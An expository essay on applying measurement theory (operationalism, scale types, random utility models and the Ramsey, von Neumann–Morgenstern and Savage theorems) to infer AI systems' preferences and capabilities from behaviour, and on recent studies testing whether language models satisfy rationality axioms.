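# Measuring AI preferences and capability levels through behavioural substitution tests

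## What it takes to turn behaviour into a measurement

A substitution test swaps one item for another and treats unchanged choices or results as a sign that the two are equal in the respect under study. Researchers apply such tests to AI systems to learn what a system prefers, meaning which options it picks over others, and what it is capable of, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions, as opposed to what it did in a given test. "Behavioural substitution test" is a descriptive name for this family of procedures, not an established term. The procedures come from economics, psychology and software evaluation, and each field has its own names for them. In all of them, the tester examines only the system's behaviour, not its internal workings.

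Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, begin their review of measurement theory with the equal-arm pan balance, a physical analogue of these tests. If object x in one pan balances object y in the other, they have the same mass, and either can be used as a counterweight in place of the other. If one pan drops, the object in it has the greater mass. We can make these comparisons without knowing what the objects are made of. With enough of them, we can assign numbers to mass and say that one thing is 2.4 times as heavy as another. It is an open question whether AI systems' choices and task results are regular enough to support numbers in the same way, and which calculations with those numbers would be meaningful.

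### Three forms of the test

Suppose an AI assistant is offered a choice between summarising a report and writing a limerick, and it chooses the report. A tester can then replace the limerick with a chess problem and see whether the choice changes. If the assistant favours neither of two options, it is indifferent between them, and either can replace the other in any further choice. These comparisons rank the options but don't show how strongly the assistant prefers one to another.

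A tester can also vary the amounts on offer. Suppose a system picks an hour of extra computing time over a five-dollar gift to a charity, picks a twelve-dollar gift over the hour, and at eight dollars takes each about equally often. Its exchange rate, the amount of one good it treats as equal to a given amount of another, is then eight dollars to the hour. The procedure is attractive because it produces a number, but that number is in dollars and does not yet measure how much the system wants anything.

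A substitution test can also keep the job the same and change the worker. For example, a software firm might give an AI system bug reports that a human engineer would have handled, then compare the repairs. If the AI's repairs are as good, the firm concludes that the system works at the engineer's level on this job. This test bears on capability rather than preference because nobody chooses between options. A bad result has more possible explanations than a tilted balance does, since the instructions may have been clumsy or the system may have held back.

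In every case, the tester infers that two things are equal because swapping them changed nothing, and must be able to say in what respect they are equal.

### Bridgman's answer

Percy Bridgman, an American physicist, took the radical view that two things that come out equal under a measuring procedure are equal in whatever the procedure registers, and nothing more. His experiments at Harvard reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had achieved before. All known gauges broke down at those pressures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), and he had to keep establishing new measures of pressure as he broke his own records. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman held that a concept is "synonymous" with the set of operations by which people measure it. Philosophers call this doctrine operationalism. An operational definition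 defines a quantity by the procedure for measuring it.

Bridgman's main example was length. To find the length of a house lot, one lays a rod end over end and counts. A surveyor measuring a large tract sights along beams of light and calculates distances from angles, which assumes that light travels in straight lines and that its geometry is Euclidean. Nobody can lay a rod to the stars. Bridgman distinguished "tactual" length, measured with the rod, from "optical" length, measured with light, and thought that strictly they should have separate names. The practical justification for a single name was that nobody had detected a numerical difference between the two where both procedures could be used.

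Few people agree on what it would be for a program to want something. An operational definition is an appealing starting point for testers of AI systems because it defines a preference as a pattern of choices, so they can work without settling that question. But if one team has a model choose between pairs of outcomes and another has it rate each outcome from 1 to 10, then on Bridgman's principle they have measured two different quantities. They shouldn't call both "preference" until something shows that the results agree. In the same way, an examination and a trial on the job define two different capabilities.

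The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that defining a quantity by the procedure used to measure it would endlessly multiply concepts of length and temperature and frustrate the search for a simple, unified account of nature. Donald Gillies raised a different objection that seems more damaging for AI. If the procedure defines the quantity, then every procedure is automatically valid. A model that had memorised an exam's answer key would, by definition, have the capability the exam measures, and nobody could even say that the exam had mismeasured it.

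Bridgman had claimed that a concept is synonymous with the operations used to measure it, but he conceded in 1938 that this was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". By the 1950s many psychologists were using operational definitions as provisional tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the debate retains a minimum condition, that two procedures can count as measuring one quantity only if their ranges overlap and their results agree in the overlap. Bridgman doubted that even this was enough, because agreement on objects that both procedures can measure does not guarantee that they measure the same quantity on objects that only one can reach. Anyone who checks an AI test against human performance on ordinary tasks, and then relies on it for tasks that no human has done, takes the same risk as an astronomer who extends the surveyor's geometry to the stars.

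### From comparisons to numbers

Two procedures can agree numerically only if each yields numbers, so we need a way to assign numbers to behaviour. In the second half of the twentieth century, psychologists and philosophers, including Patrick Suppes and Duncan Luce, developed a theory of how to do this, called the representational theory of measurement. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divide the work into two problems. The first is to justify assigning numbers to things, and the second is to determine how far that assignment is unique.

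Measurement starts with a set of objects and one or more observed relations among them. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of the set of people now living and the relation "was born before". For preferences, the objects are options, and a ≽ b means "the chooser likes a at least as much as b". Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, require this relation to be transitive (if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c) and connected (for any a and b, a ≽ b or b ≽ a, or both). A relation with both properties is a weak order. The chooser is indifferent between a and b when a ≽ b and b ≽ a both hold. By transitivity, indifferent options stand in the same relation to everything else in the set, which justifies substituting one for the other in a test.

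Next comes a map f from the objects to numbers that preserves the structure:

f(a) ≥ f(b) if and only if a ≽ b.

Mathematicians call such a map a homomorphism. Two objects can have the same number, just as two people can have the same weight. When the objects are options and the relation is preference, f is a utility function.

A representation theorem is a proof that a map of this kind exists if the observed comparisons obey stated axioms. For a finite set with a weak order, the proof is short. Let f(a) be the number of objects x in the set for which a ≽ x. If a ≽ b, then by transitivity a ≽ x whenever b ≽ x, so f(a) ≥ f(b). If a ≽ b fails, then b ≽ a by connectedness, so f(b) counts every object that f(a) counts. It also counts b itself, which f(a) does not, so f(b) > f(a). Therefore a ≽ b exactly when f(a) ≥ f(b). The axioms are also necessary, because ≥ among numbers is transitive and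 connected, and a relation that lacks either property cannot match it.

Suppes and Zinnes point out that any finite system of observations has the same structure as some numerical system, provided one accepts contrived relations among the numbers. A numerical representation is worth having when it matches the observations to familiar relations, such as "greater than", or to addition.

A pan balance can yield numbers that add. Let x∘y be the combination of x and y in the same pan. Suppose that the grouping of objects makes no difference, that adding equal objects to both pans never reverses the tilt, that two objects together always outweigh either alone, and that enough copies of a small object will outweigh any large one. Given these conditions and a technical one about the existence of small objects, there is a map f with f(x∘y) = f(x) + f(y). Hermann von Helmholtz set out the idea in 1887,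 and Otto Hölder published an improved set of axioms in 1901. The conditions are claims about what happens on the balance, and a bad enough balance will violate them.

Preferences and capabilities have no obvious equivalent of putting two weights in the same pan. Two chess programs running on one computer do not play with the sum of their strengths. Because nobody could find a way to combine psychological quantities like this, a majority on a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded in 1940 that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied that what matters about a measurement is how far its numbers can be changed without losing information, whatever observations they came from. Theorists later supported his view by showing how to turn ordered comparisons into numbers as informative as temperature readings,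 for example by using choices between gambles or the joint effects of two factors (conjoint measurement).

### What one may state on each scale

A uniqueness theorem specifies which changes to the numbers preserve the comparisons they represent. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent these choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Any change that keeps the order is allowed, so the scale is ordinal. On an interval scale, only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, so one can replace every x with αx + β, where α is positive. On a ratio scale, only the unit is arbitrary, so one can only multiply every x by a positive α. Counting uses an absolute scale, which allows no changes.

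A statement about measured values is meaningful, on Stevens's criterion, if it stays true or stays false under every allowed change.

| Scale type | Allowed change | Example | "Higher" | "Twice the difference" | "Twice as much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Mohs hardness of minerals | Meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Interval | x → αx + β, α > 0 | Celsius temperature | Meaningful | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
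| Ratio | x → αx, α > 0 | Length, mass | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Absolute | None | A count of people in a room | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |

Temperature illustrates the interval row. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The step from 20 to 40 is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 36 and 18, so the claim survives. But 20 is twice 10, and 68 is not twice 50. "Twice as hot" is a remark about where somebody put the zero. In algebra, a ratio of differences loses both constants,

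(αx + β − αy − β) / (αu + β − αv − β) = (x − y) / (u − v),

whereas in the ratio (αx + β) / (αy + β) the β stays.

Averaging scores causes a less obvious problem. Suppose judges' scores are only ordinal, and system X gets a 1 and a 5 while system Y gets a 2 and a 3. X has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 3.5 keeps all four scores in the same order, but it lowers X's mean to 2.25, which puts Y ahead.

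A percentage score on a test of AI systems can be misread in the same way. It is on an absolute scale as a count of solved tasks, so "X solved twice as many tasks as Y" is a plain fact, but it may be only an ordinal measure of capability, because a different mix of easy and hard tasks would have changed the gap between the two systems. Suppes and Zinnes used the term "pseudopointer" for instruments that give direct readings nobody has matched to an established scale, and complained that they were common in psychology.

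Stevens made a mistake of this kind himself. He had people assign numbers directly to how loud sounds seemed and took the results to form a ratio scale. Narens and Luce object that one can state a scale type precisely only in terms of an explicit set of axioms for the procedure, and that intuition about the numbers is no substitute. So if a language model answers "8 out of 10" when somebody asks how much it likes an outcome, the answer has no scale type yet, however reliably the model repeats it. (Narens and Luce also doubt that Stevens's criterion is the whole story about meaningfulness. They regard the conditions under which it is adequate as unsettled.)

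### Three systems with no ranking

Some patterns of behaviour don't support even the ordinal measurement in the table. For example, three AI systems, A, B and C, could rank as follows on three types of task:

| Place | Coding | Translation | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose one system counts as more capable than another if it does better on more of three task types, namely coding, proofs and translation. A does better than B on coding and proofs, B does better than C on coding and translation, and C does better than A on translation and proofs. By this rule, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A numerical capability score f would then need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. More data would not help, because the cycle does not come from measurement error.

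One could still assign A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, and say that x beats y whenever x − y leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. This reproduces all three results, but Suppes and Zinnes rule out this kind of contrived relation, since a higher number no longer means a better system.

The more sensible solutions all replace the original relation with another. Suppose the best, middle and worst places correspond to 90, 70 and 50 per cent of tasks solved. Averaging gives every system 70, a three-way tie. Counting coding double gives the order A, B, C, while counting translation double gives B, C, A. The winner therefore depends on the weights, and the comparisons themselves give no basis for choosing them. One could instead call a system more capable only when it does at least as well on every task type and better on some. That relation is transitive, but here it ranks no pair, so connectedness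 fails. A tester has to decide which of these relations the word "capable" stands for before measuring anything.

Choices can also form a cycle. In an exercise from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying would be cowardly. The usual verdict is that such a chooser is irrational. Mapping Ignorance's *The rise and fall of the representational theory of measurement (2)* gives the standard argument, in which the person pays a little for each exchange and ends up with the original option and less money. That criticism doesn't apply to A, B and C, which are merely good at different things.

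A defender of Maurice could remove the cycle by treating staying at home after refusing the mountains as a different option from staying at home after refusing Rome. Some distinctions like this are reasonable, but if the tester splits options finely enough, the transitivity axiom becomes untestable because no pattern of choices could violate it.

### Choices that vary

All of this assumed that each comparison comes out the same way every time, but human choices vary, and so do those of language models, which usually generate their answers with some randomness. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also notes that equality among numbers is transitive, but the comparisons people can actually make reveal only approximate equality, which is not. If a test can detect only gaps of five points or more, it will treat a system with a true success rate of 70 per cent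 as equal to one at 67, and the one at 67 as equal to one at 64, but it will distinguish 70 from 64. A series of substitutions that each make no noticeable difference can therefore add up to a large one.

The usual response is to record frequencies. Let P(a, b) be the proportion of trials in which a wins against b, or in which the chooser takes a. In a random utility model the utility of each option varies by chance from one trial to the next, so that the frequencies reveal differences in utility. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each utility follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², and that the option with the larger draw wins. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, and therefore

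P(a, b) = N( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ²(a) + σ²(b)) ),

where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution: N(0) is one half, and N(1) about 0.84. Luce's ratio rule, from 1959, uses a positive strength v for each option instead:

P(a, b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

With strengths of 3 and 1, a wins three times in four.

These formulas are representation claims, and data can refute them. Suppes and Zinnes prove that strengths satisfying Luce's rule exist if, for every three options,

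P(a, b) · P(b, c) · P(c, a) = P(b, a) · P(c, b) · P(a, c).

The condition is that odds multiply. If a beats b at 3 to 1 and b beats c at 2 to 1, then a must beat c at 6 to 1, or 85.7 per cent of the time. If a beats c only 60 per cent of the time in a long run of trials, no set of strengths fits. Thurstone's model with equal variances predicts about 86.5 per cent from the same two results. The gap between the two predictions would reach two standard errors only after roughly 7,000 comparisons of a with c, so a small experiment will rarely tell the models apart.

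Neither formula can fit the three systems in the earlier example. If one of the three task types is picked at random, A beats B with probability 2/3, as B does C and C does A. The two sides of the condition above are then 8/27 and 1/27, so Luce's rule fails. Thurstone's model fails because an option with better than even chances must have the larger mean, so A's mean would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's. A program that fits Luce's rule to these results will still produce ratings, but it will rate all three systems equally and so predict even chances in contests that actually go two to one.

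The scale type of the ratings can also mislead. Multiplying all of Luce's strengths by the same positive constant leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the strengths are on a ratio scale. But the rule can also be written in terms of the logarithm of v, and the same data then give a scale on which one may only add a constant. Another rewriting gives an interval scale. Thurstone's means also form an interval scale when the common variance is left open. Suppes and Zinnes see no mathematical ground for calling any one of these the correct scale, and leave the choice to convenience. So if v(a) = 3 and v(b) = 1, the claim that an AI model "values a three times as much as b" has a clear meaning only as another way of stating that the model picks a over b three times out of four.

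### The objection about actual measuring

Critics of the representational theory object that it leaves out most of what people do when they measure something. As the philosopher Conrad Heilmann summarises the objection in *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, the theory reduces measurement to representation and ignores both error and the construction of reliable instruments. Luce and Suppes accept much of this. They say the formal analysis covers only a small portion of the problems of experimental design and leaves out matters such as the lighting of visual stimuli and the balance between left-hand and right-hand responses. For a language model, the counterparts would be the wording of a question and the order of its options.

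Thurstone's and Luce's formulas only partly answer the objection, because they allow for inconsistent choices but not for a biased test. If a model tends to choose whichever option comes first, and the tester always lists a before b, the choice frequencies will be stable but will partly reflect the order of the options.

Heilmann proposes reading the theory as a library of theorems about when qualitative relations can be represented numerically, rather than defending it as an account of measuring. The mathematics doesn't require that anyone has observed the relations, or even that the objects exist, so the theorems can be used to work out concepts before there is any instrument. They can also be used for what he calls backwards engineering, in which one starts with numbers already in use and works out which comparisons would have to hold for them to make sense. Economists, for example, had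 been using discount rates for the future since the 1920s and 1930s when Tjalling Koopmans gave the practice an axiomatic basis in 1960. Capability scores for AI systems look like a good candidate for the same treatment.

If the theorems only clarify concepts, this reply leaves the critics' question unanswered, because somebody still has to explain how to get from a clear concept to a trustworthy test. The modest reading is nonetheless useful for AI, because quoting ratios from ordinal data is a conceptual mistake that no improvement in the instrument will fix.

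In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Elija Perrier wants to evaluate AI systems using measurement theory, metrology (the science of physical units and calibration) and the statistical methods of mental testing. The objects would be AI systems, the relation would be "is at least as capable as", perhaps for a stated set of tasks, and the map would assign each system a number. Perrier sorts AI measurements by scale type. Leaderboard position is ordinal, while training time, energy use and parameter count are ratio quantities. His interval example is a capability score from a statistical model of test answers, which he labels hypothetical.

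His most practical proposal is a rule of disclosure. Anyone who makes a measurement claim about an AI system would have to declare four things: the empirical objects and relations, the numerical structure, the map between them, and the changes of scale that leave the information intact. For the three systems above, the declaration would break down at the third item. Many published scores would probably break down at the fourth, since their authors rarely state which transformations they regard as harmless. The paper is an extended abstract that sketches a programme; it contains no new theorem and no measured system. (Two of its printed conditions also have the inequality the wrong way round, so that the more capable system would get the lower number.)

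Perrier's list of open problems includes orderings that are not transitive or not complete, along with some problems that don't arise with a pan balance. A block of iron keeps its mass between weighings, but a company may retrain its model between two comparisons. "A beats B" and "B beats C" are then results about two different systems, both called B.

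## Utility from choices between gambles

Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals a ranking, but not whether they like coffee almost as much as tea or only slightly more than milk. To find out, a tester can offer a choice between a guaranteed coffee and a ticket that gives tea if some event happens and milk if it doesn't. The more likely the event has to be before the person chooses the ticket, the closer coffee is to tea in value to the person. But the decision depends on both how much the person likes each drink and how likely they think the event is, and one choice cannot separate the two.

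### Ramsey's coin

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey found a way to separate a person's probabilities from their utilities. His method needs an event that the person considers exactly as likely as not, identified from their choices alone. The event must also be what Ramsey called ethically neutral, meaning that the person doesn't care whether it happens, apart from what they win or lose by it. A coin toss is ethically neutral for nearly everyone, but the result of a cup final isn't for a supporter of one of the teams.

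Take an ethically neutral proposition p and somebody who prefers tea to milk. Offer a choice between "tea if p, milk otherwise" and "milk if p, tea otherwise". If the person is indifferent, p has a probability of one half for them. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* assumes, as Ramsey did, that people weigh the desirability of each outcome by their degree of belief that it will happen. Write b for the degree of belief in p, and t and m for the desirabilities of tea and milk. Indifference then means

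b·t + (1 − b)·m = b·m + (1 − b)·t,

which rearranges to (2b − 1)(t − m) = 0. Since t and m differ, b must be ½. Ethical neutrality is what allows the same t on both sides. For the football supporter, tea after a win and tea after a defeat could have different desirabilities, and the equation would have too many unknowns.

Using such a coin, the tester can compare differences in desirability. Suppose a person is indifferent between "α if heads, δ if tails" and "β if heads, γ if tails". Each prize has weight one half, so α + δ = β + γ, and therefore α − β = γ − δ. If the person is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss for tea or milk, coffee is exactly midway between tea and milk in desirability. The tester can then look for something midway between coffee and tea, and keep dividing the scale in this way. *The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey, explains that the result is an interval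 scale.

Ramsey could then use these utilities to measure belief. Suppose milk has utility 0 for somebody and tea has utility 1. If that person values a drink with utility 0.25 exactly as much as the gamble "tea if it rains tomorrow, milk otherwise", their degree of belief in rain is 0.25, provided that the rain doesn't change what the drinks are worth to them.

Much of Ramsey's system depends on there being an ethically neutral proposition, but philosophers have often questioned whether any proposition is strictly neutral. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott describes Ramsey's axioms as a sketch of a somewhat incomplete representation theorem and offers a new theorem that does not use ethical neutrality.

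### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), avoided the problem of belief by starting with gambles whose probabilities everybody knows, as with a roulette wheel. A lottery gives each outcome a stated probability. If L and N are lotteries, αL + (1 − α)N is the lottery in which one plays L with probability α and N otherwise. In a common modern form, their theorem uses four axioms about a chooser's preferences among lotteries. Completeness (another name for connectedness) and transitivity make the preferences a weak order. The other two concern mixtures of lotteries:

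- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some probability α strictly between 0 and 1 makes the chooser indifferent between M and αL + (1 − α)N.
- Independence: for any N and any α above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N.

Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. For someone who prefers a dollar to nothing and nothing to death, it implies that some risk of death is small enough to accept for a dollar. People often recoil from this idea, but driving across town for a bargain also means accepting a small risk of death to save money.

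Under the independence axiom, replacing one prize in a gamble with another that you value equally leaves the gamble exactly as attractive, just as swapping equal weights leaves a pan balance level. Suppose that you are indifferent between a concert ticket and £50, and that a raffle offers a one-in-ten chance of the ticket and otherwise an umbrella. By independence, the raffle will be exactly as attractive to you if the organisers replace the ticket with £50. Nine times in ten you get the umbrella either way, and the tenth time you get one of two things you value equally. Some goods are worth more together, like a left and a right glove, but this is consistent with the axiom because a raffle of this kind never delivers both prizes.

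The proof consists mostly of such substitutions. Take a finite list of outcomes, with A the best and C the worst. By continuity, for every outcome x in between there is a probability u(x) at which the chooser is indifferent between x and a ticket that pays A with probability u(x) and C otherwise. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Now take any lottery L that gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and replace each outcome with its equivalent ticket. By independence, the chooser is indifferent to every replacement. At the end the only prizes left are A and C, and the overall chance of A is

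p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

We can do the same to another lottery M. Between two tickets that pay only A or C, the chooser prefers the one with the higher chance of A, which also follows from independence. So the chooser prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. This result is a representation theorem. By the accompanying uniqueness theorem, any other function whose expected values rank lotteries in the same way has the form au + b, where a > 0.

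People break the independence axiom in a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. With u(0) set at 0, the first choice requires 0.11·u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m) and the second requires the reverse. The only difference between the two problems is that the first adds an 89 per cent chance of one million to both options.

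Defenders of the axiom regard the pattern as a mistake. Others think it reasonable to give weight to certainty itself, or to the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million. One can keep the axiom by counting "nothing, after refusing a million" as a different outcome from plain "nothing". But this has the same drawback as splitting Maurice's travel options to remove his cycle, since it can make the axiom untestable.

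### The standard gamble

The proof also describes a measuring procedure, called the standard gamble. Let a chooser rank A above B and B above C, and offer B for certain against a gamble between A and C. Raise the chance of A from 0 until the chooser no longer prefers B. If the point of indifference is a 70 per cent chance of A, then

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The 1 and the 0 are conventions, and another tester could just as well multiply every number by 50 and add 10.

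| Comparison | Original scale | Rescaled (50u + 10) | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of A, B, C | 1, 0.7, 0 | 60, 45, 10 | The order does |
| Step from C to B, divided by step from B to A | 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3 | 35 / 15 = 7/3 | Yes |
| B for certain against a 50–50 gamble on A or C | 0.7 against 0.5 | 45 against 35 | Yes |
| B as a fraction of A | 0.70 | 0.75 | No |

B is as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, but it is meaningless to say that B is "70 per cent as good as A". Utilities can't be compared between choosers either, because each chooser's scale has its own zero and unit. If one AI model puts B at 0.7 and another puts it at 0.4, the second doesn't necessarily value B less. It may just value A much more.

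The number also mixes how much someone likes an outcome with their attitude to risk. Suppose the choice is between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10. Somebody who cares only about the average payout is indifferent when the chance of $30 is 50 per cent, which gives $20 a utility of 0.5. A cautious person might need a 70 per cent chance. A utility of 0.7 is correct by definition, but we can't tell from the choices whether going from $20 to $30 matters less to this person than going from $10 to $20, or whether they dislike gambling.

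### When nobody states the probabilities

Most decisions come without stated odds. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, dealt with them in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He treated the options as acts, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. If a person can bet on either of two events for the same prize, the bet they choose shows which event they think is more likely. With enough events, these comparisons determine numerical probabilities. In place of independence, Savage used the sure-thing principle, under which consequences that two acts share whenever some event happens do not affect the choice between them. He proved that a chooser who obeys his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with one probability for each event and a utility scale that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

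The probabilities are unique only if a consequence has the same utility in every state, and choices can't establish that. The ranking of gambles depends only on the products of each state's probability and the utility of the consequence in that state. A probability of 0.5 with a utility of 1 gives the same product as a probability of 0.25 with a utility of 2.

Suppose an AI system bets on tomorrow's weather, and treats a pound paid if it rains as equal to a pound paid if it stays dry. The system could think rain is as likely as not and value a pound at 1 whatever the weather. It could also put the chance of rain at 0.25 and value a pound at 2 if it rains and at 2/3 if it doesn't. Under both descriptions, probability times value is 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather. Each bet on the weather therefore has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so more bets of this kind can't tell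 them apart.

Robert Aumann described a similar case in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man's wife faces an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him without her. Under Savage's method, that choice would imply that he thinks she is more likely to live than the coin is to land his way.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, raises a further problem with applying Savage's axioms to AI models. The axioms restrict preferences over every conceivable act, but a tester has only a finite list of answers. The tests designed for finite data come from the study of budget choices.

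### Do the choices constitute the utilities?

One response to the weather example is that there is nothing further to find out. On this view, which defines utility operationally in Bridgman's manner, having a utility of 0.7 for B just is having preferences of a certain shape, and the same goes for degrees of belief. If two descriptions fit all of a system's preferences equally well, no fact makes either one right, and we choose the simpler by convention. Realists think instead that beliefs and desires are states that lead to choices, so choices are evidence for them but may be incomplete evidence. Ramsey seems to have moved between these readings. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced the psychological account of probability in his earlier essay with one on which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

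In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a problem for using the theorems to infer a person's real beliefs. Suppose a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, and let P be the probabilities that the theorem supplies. We could instead describe the person as having degrees of belief b = 9P + 1, which run from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. These aren't probabilities, because they don't add up properly. For example, rain and no rain at 5.5 each would make 11, while certainty is 10. Yet if the person subtracts 1 from each degree before weighing the utilities, every preference stays the same. So the preferences show that we can describe the person as having probabilities, but not that the person actually has them.

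Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems can't serve as foundations for decision theory. Real people break the axioms, as in Allais's problem, so a theorem that applies only to those who obey them can't establish what real people's utilities are. And being representable as maximising expected utility doesn't give someone a reason to maximise it. The natural fallback is to assign people the utilities that best fit their choices, which is roughly what everybody does in practice. But this requires a measure of fit, and the axioms don't provide one.

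In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), Kenny Easwaran starts with probabilities and utilities instead of deriving them from preferences. He assumes that one should prefer an act that turns out better in every state, and adds conditions under which one should be indifferent between acts. Expected utility rankings follow, along with verdicts in some cases where the expected utilities are infinite or undefined. This lets a realist justify expected utility without defining anything in terms of preference. It doesn't help with measurement, because the probabilities and utilities still have to be found. A realist who tests AI systems therefore needs evidence about their beliefs besides the bets.

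### Whether language models satisfy the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, scoring each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied them. Models that reason before answering scored consistently higher than models that answer immediately. Tak and colleagues conclude that the non-reasoning models often fail even basic requirements, so using them in economic or game-theoretic settings is ungrounded. How much a high score shows depends on the design of each test.

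To test completeness, the researchers asked the model to choose between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then asked again with the order reversed. The model could answer A, B or "Indifferent", and it passed if it chose the same option, or "Indifferent", both times. An answer such as "incomparable" counted as a failure, as did always picking whichever option came first, though the two are very different. To test transitivity, they built triples of options and asked about every pair. One triple consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result. A model that picked A or B at random would pass three times in four, because only two of the eight possible patterns of answers form a cycle.

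The continuity test was a standard gamble. The models chose between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of the $30 rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five. A model passed if it switched only once. This is a good check that a model responds sensibly to probabilities, but it hardly tests continuity. A chooser who took the sure $20 at every chance below 100 per cent would violate the continuity axiom but still pass. No finite grid could do much better because, as Andrews notes, continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options.

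The prompts for continuity and independence also told the model that its goal should be to maximise its monetary gain. Tak and colleagues wanted to ensure that the models ranked the prizes in the expected order, which the construction of the gambles requires. But the instruction gives the model the preference that a standard gamble would otherwise measure. A model that follows it by comparing averages will switch at 50 per cent, whatever its own attitude to risk, if it has one. The sample question for independence is even easier. Both options pay $10 with a 33 per cent chance, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. Anyone who wants more money gets this right, including people whose choices follow Allais's pattern.

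Other experiments in the paper left the goal unstated, and reasoning models still tended to behave as money-maximisers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble's average payout exceeded it. It is hard to tell whether this reflects a preference for money or an assumption about what the question is for. When the researchers offered the same model $20 or $30, it wrote in its reasoning that an AI can't receive money and that the proper reply was "Indifferent", but it then answered B, the $30.

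The measured utilities also changed with the wording of the prompt. When prompted to act mildly afraid, the model never gambled, so there was no switching point to measure. In another task, Qwen3-4B would pay $7.89 on average for small objects such as a mug but would sell them for $5.17, so someone could in principle make an average of $2.72 by selling it an object and buying it back. Humans usually make the opposite error, asking more to sell an object than they would pay for it.

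The models also strongly preferred a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds. Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion, and Savage's theory excludes it. In the sample question, both urns hold 50 balls and a red ball wins $30. One urn has 25 red balls, and the mixture in the other is unknown. A chooser violates the theory by picking the known urn both when red wins and when the other colour wins, because each colour in the unknown urn would then need a probability below one half, although the two must add up to one. Picking the known urn only when red wins is consistent with the theory, because the chooser may suspect that the other urn has few red balls. Some later theories allow ambiguity aversion by letting the chooser hold a set of probabilities and judge each gamble by the worst of them.

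Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested only transitivity in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, running choice experiments from human psychology on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models generally satisfied the axiom, and violations occurred only in the versions tuned for chat or for following instructions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) addresses what counts as a violation when a model's choice is a probability distribution over two answers. A chooser may have one ranking and apply it with errors, or may hold several rankings and draw a different one each time. In the second case, the majority choices can form a cycle even if every ranking is transitive, as happened when the three task types ranked the systems A, B and C in a circle.

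A harder problem for the standard gamble is that models can give one ranking when they choose and another when they set prices. The post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 calls to four models, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models saw 28 pairs of gambles, each with a likely small prize on one side and an unlikely large one on the other. In separate calls, a model chose between the two and named a selling price for each. If q is the share of choices that favour the safer gamble and r the share of comparisons in which it gets the higher price, the rate of disagreement is

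q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r.

For example, that is 0.59 when q = 0.8 and r = 0.35. Randomness alone would produce some disagreement, so the post also gives the minimum disagreement possible given the two shares, which is the gap between q and r.

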